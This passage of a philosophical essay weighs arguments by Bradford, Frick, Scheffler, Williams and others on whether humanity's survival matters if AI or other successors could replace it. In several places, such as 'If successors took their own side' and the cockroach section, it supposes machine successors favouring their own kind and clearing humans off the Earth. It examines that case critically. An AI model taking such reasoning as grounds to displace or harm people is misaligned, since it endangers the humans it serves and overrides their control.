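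Humanity seems to meet this condition. Humans painted the caves at Lascaux, invented writing and walked on the Moon. Successors could do greater things, but humans would still be the ones who did these. If such achievements help make humanity valuable, no later species could have quite the same value.

Bradford also thinks the reasons to protect things of this kind become stronger as they become rarer. If n objects share the feature that makes them irreplaceable, she suggests that

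degree of irreplaceability ≈ 1/n

The last Stradivarius would then be 650 times as irreplaceable as each one is now. If the formula applied to people, successors would have a much stronger reason to protect the last hundred humans than to protect any particular hundred out of eight billion.

But Bradford doesn't think her account explains the irreplaceable value of persons. Some paintings are more valuable than others, and their value depends on historical accident, whereas people generally think that all persons matter equally because they are persons. Her account therefore fits humanity as a historical object better than it fits individual persons.

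She also doesn't think irreplaceable value always comes first. She imagines a demon who will destroy a schlocky Thomas Kinkade painting unless you live on thin gruel for the rest of your life. She thinks you should let the demon destroy it, even though it is irreplaceable. Someone who relies on her account still has to argue that humanity's value is closer to a Monet's than to a Kinkade's.

### Future generations

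Everyone alive today will be dead in little more than a century, so anyone who wants humanity to survive must want something other than these people to continue. The essay *‘Humanity’* observes that the word seems to refer to something like a corporate body, independent of its current members.

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick compares two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that people should maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity.

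Frick's second reason does not depend on the claim that adding happy people makes the world better. A couple who decide against having a child deprive nobody, but if every couple did the same, humanity would end. The second reason would count against that outcome even if everyone had chosen freely, whereas on person-affecting views there is little wrong with it. But this reason does not favor a large population. Humanity would survive with ten million members, so successors who respected its final value might still keep only a few of us.

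Samuel Scheffler's argument concerns people alive now. He imagines that you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He thinks many people who knew this would lose their enthusiasm for much of what they do. A scientist might see little point in working on a cure for cancer that was fifty years away. Scheffler expects a similar loss of enthusiasm in a second case, in which everyone becomes infertile and humanity dies out without anyone dying early.

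Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* concludes that, in one sense, the survival of humanity matters more to people than their own survival. Everyone knows they will die, and most people manage to care about things anyway. The imminent end of humanity would threaten their ability to care about anything much more than the prospect of their own death does.

Scheffler's argument gives people a reason to want humanity to continue, but it has two limits. First, it may not require human successors. A cancer researcher needs patients with human bodies, but a mathematician could leave an unfinished proof to a machine. Second, it applies only to people with projects to lose, so after the last human had died, it would give successors no reason to wish that humans were still there.

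### Bringing valuing into the world

Another argument is that humans make the universe better by valuing things in it. Saturn's rings existed long before anyone thought them beautiful. According to this argument, a universe with humans contains more value because more valuing happens in it.

*The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* (Philosopher's Beard) replies that things matter to beings other than humans. Other animals have interests, sentient life probably exists beyond the Earth, and post-human successors would also care about things. Sunlight matters even to plants, because they need it.

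The point about plants is weak, because a thing can need something without valuing it, as a car needs oil. Animals are a better example, since a dog can want its owner to come home, though it presumably can't consider whether the owner deserves its devotion. Conscious successors are the most serious difficulty, because they might reflect on their values more carefully than humans do and find beauty in things we can't perceive.

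The argument also assumes that more valuing means more value. A man who values his collection of stolen passports does not improve the world by doing so, and valuing cruelty would make a society worse. Even if valuing were always good, beings other than humans could do it, so the argument supports keeping humans in an otherwise unconscious universe but not keeping them alongside successors who can also value things.

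A narrower version of the claim survives this objection. Some things may be good only for people who value them in a human way. If no successor ever came to like limericks or village cricket, nobody would enjoy them after humans were gone, and that would be a real loss.

### Taking our own side

Larry Page thought preferring humans to machines was a prejudice. According to a Business Insider report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". In a New York Times account quoted by If Anyone Builds It, Page expected that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win.

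Critics model the term "speciesist" on "racist". Scott Alexander doubts that it fits everyone who wants humanity to survive. He asks whether Native Americans would have been racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and they plainly would not have been. But he is defending rights to life, liberty and property that machines could have too, so his argument doesn't justify favouring humans simply for being human.

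In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans. He found it unsurprising that humans are more important to us. Critics often assume that anyone who favours humans must also think they are more important in an absolute sense, but Williams thought that idea made no sense, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. He thought it was just as confused to feel that human life is absurd because the universe is so large.

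Williams also denied that favouring humans works in the same way as racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of their victims. But "it's a human being" seems to be a reason on its own. Rescuers who hear that people are trapped in a burning building don't first ask how rational they are. Williams accepted that, despite this difference, the preference could still be a prejudice.

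Williams mainly challenged people who would replace "human" with some other standard, such as self-awareness or rationality. If these qualities count because we care about them, being human can count for the same reason. If they count because the universe is better with them in it, the critic has brought back the idea of cosmic importance that he rejected.

Williams shows that people can favour their own species without making a mistake about the universe. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* object that critics of speciesism need no cosmic viewpoint either, since a person can judge from a human point of view that humans matter no more than other animals. This seems right, so someone who prefers to be impartial need not be making a mistake.

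Williams argued against one kind of impartiality, in which utilitarians such as Peter Singer sometimes appeal to an imaginary observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought that really doing this, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that the observer would also take in happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers on Williams's behalf that other people's pleasures would give such a tormented mind little consolation.

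Williams gives a good reason to doubt that humans could live impartially, but a weaker one to doubt that an impartial ranking of worlds could be correct. A nurse who felt every patient's pain, for example, would be unable to work, but her distress would not show which patient she ought to treat first.

### If successors took their own side

Williams imagined benevolent aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture. Some people would collaborate and others would resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thought the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea that people already have.

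But if loyalty allows humans to favour their own kind, it should also allow aliens and machines to favour theirs. A successor that wanted the Earth for its own kind could then defend that aim with Williams's argument.

Williams could accept this. He quoted the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that the tiger attacking him was in the right and that he was also in the right to strike it down. On this view, neither side has to prove the other wrong before defending itself. This position is coherent, but it doesn't help show that the world is better with humans in it. Loyalty would lead humans and their successors to opposite conclusions, and humans who resisted could not expect a neutral party to join them.

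Loyalty also has limits in ordinary life. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter instead of a stranger's child, but he may not take the other child's kidney for her. If similar limits apply between species, successors would be allowed to build more homes for their own kind than for ours, but not to kill us. Humans would likewise be allowed to prefer a human future, but not to enslave conscious machines. But these limits come from what everyone owes to everyone else, so the way they protect humans does not depend on loyalty.

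Cohen, Bradford and Frick are less exposed to this objection. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, anyone has a reason to preserve it, even a machine with no fondness for people. But once successors existed, they would be valuable too, with achievements that nobody else could have been the first to make. Cohen's bias would therefore give people a reason to keep humanity rather than replace it with successors, but if people created successors anyway, it would give them a reason to keep both.

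### Whether cockroaches count too

Each species of cockroach is also a particular thing with a history that nothing new could acquire. The arguments for keeping humanity differ in whether they also apply to cockroaches and whether they count against a slow change into something post-human.

| Version | Does it protect cockroaches? | Does it oppose gradual change? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Yes, if they have intrinsic value | Only where something valuable disappears |
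| Bradford | Yes, if their history helps to make them valuable | Probably not, if the same lineage continues |
| Frick | Only if their species have final value | It depends on what counts as humanity surviving |
| Scheffler | Only if people's projects depend on them | Not while descendants can continue people's projects |
| Williams | No, but people may choose to care about them | Not while people see their descendants as their own |

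Bradford suggests that being antique helps make an object valuable. If age alone did the same for a species, cockroaches would have a stronger claim than humans, because their ancestors existed long before ours walked upright. A defender of humans would have to appeal to what humans have done in their shorter time, which seems reasonable. Someone can think that the extinction of any species is a loss, and that human extinction would be a greater one because humans have produced works like *Hamlet*.

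Williams called insects "truly wonderful" and thought it made no sense to say that it is simply better for humans to flourish than for insects to. He thought people use insecticides because humans matter more to people. A successor that cleared humans off its land could give a similar explanation.

### Gradual change and replacement

Over many generations, Latin became French in Paris and Italian in Rome. Parents and children always understood each other, so Latin never had a last speaker as some languages do. Humanity could become post-human in the same way, without anyone dying early or any generation feeling that strangers had replaced it.

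None of the five versions clearly forbids this. Frick leaves open what would count as humanity surviving. Cohen's bias gives people a reason to hold on to valuable things that a change would destroy, such as music, but it would be strange to want humanity never to change. Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose building superintelligence now, say that a civilisation locked for ever into the values of the twenty-first century sounds dystopian to them. Nebel's approach explains why. Parents who love a baby don't try to keep it a baby, because growing up is good for it. Applying this to humanity would require knowing which changes count as growing up.

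Uploading is harder to judge. A perfect copy of the Sistine ceiling was not painted by Michelangelo, and if an uploaded mind is only a copy of a person, it may lack that person's history in the same way. If engineers instead replaced a brain one cell at a time while its owner kept talking, it would be more natural to say the same person had survived. Philosophers disagree about both cases.

How much biology matters depends on what "human" means. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, one of Williams's critics, imagines we discover that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks few people would mind, and infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that the silicon people would still be human in the everyday sense, which is the sense Williams's argument needs, even if biologists put them in a separate species. If Grau is right, loyalty to humanity could extend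 to descendants with very different bodies. But the limits of that loyalty would then be unclear, since a machine shaped by human stories and jokes might also qualify.

A slow change to humanity can still be bad, because it also matters who chooses the change and what is lost in it. If Williams's aliens spent centuries on their painless improvements, the resisters would still object that outsiders were deciding what humanity should become. Neil Levy's assimilation machine, which turns willing people into members of the majority one at a time, suggests that something can be lost even when everyone consents.

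AI may not bring gradual change. Scott Alexander doubts that humans will merge with AIs by default. He notes that surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but that it would be a terrible idea. Merging with an AI would mean rewiring the whole brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still yours. If he is right, successors are more likely to arrive as separate beings, and the question will be whether humans survive beside them.

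### Whether the end of the species would matter in itself

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Émile Torres, 2025) divides views of extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for instance because it kills people. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterwards is also bad. On pro-extinctionist views, a world without humans would be better. Cohen's and Frick's arguments support further-loss views.

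Philosopher's Beard defends something close to an equivalence view. The essay argues that disaster films have taught people to confuse the horror of dying out with the state of having died out. *Homo sapiens* is a category biologists use to sort creatures, so it has no plans and no interest in its own survival. Individuals care about their children and their countries, which would end if humanity did, but not about the species itself. Once everyone had gone, nobody would be left to notice. The ancient philosopher Epicurus similarly argued that death should not concern us because we never experience it.

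Humanity's extinction could be a loss even if a species has no plans or interests. The Sistine Chapel has none either, and many people think its destruction would be a loss. Someone who thinks only welfare matters can deny this, but then the disagreement is about whether anything has impersonal value, and pointing out that a species isn't a person won't settle it.

The argument that nobody would notice has a similar weakness. If a painless gas killed a sleeping family on a remote island and nobody ever found out, most people would still think something terrible had happened. Epicurus would disagree, but his view is hard to accept about individuals, so it doesn't securely support a view about the species. The argument also wouldn't apply to a future with conscious successors, who could notice that humans had gone and might miss them.

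The claim that people don't care about the species itself is more persuasive. Suppose everyone becomes infertile, as in Scheffler's second case, but conscious machines will inherit the Earth. The machines have learned human languages, want to finish the work people leave behind, and will look after the last generation kindly. Someone who finds this nearly as good as having grandchildren cares mainly about continuing a civilisation, while someone who still finds it desolate cares about humans in particular and can draw on Cohen and Williams to defend the feeling.

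The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the human species will be partial ones, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons to prolong it, but he expects impartial considerations to eventually favour ending it sooner. Our descendants might then have to choose between loyalty to humanity and an impartial duty to let it die out.
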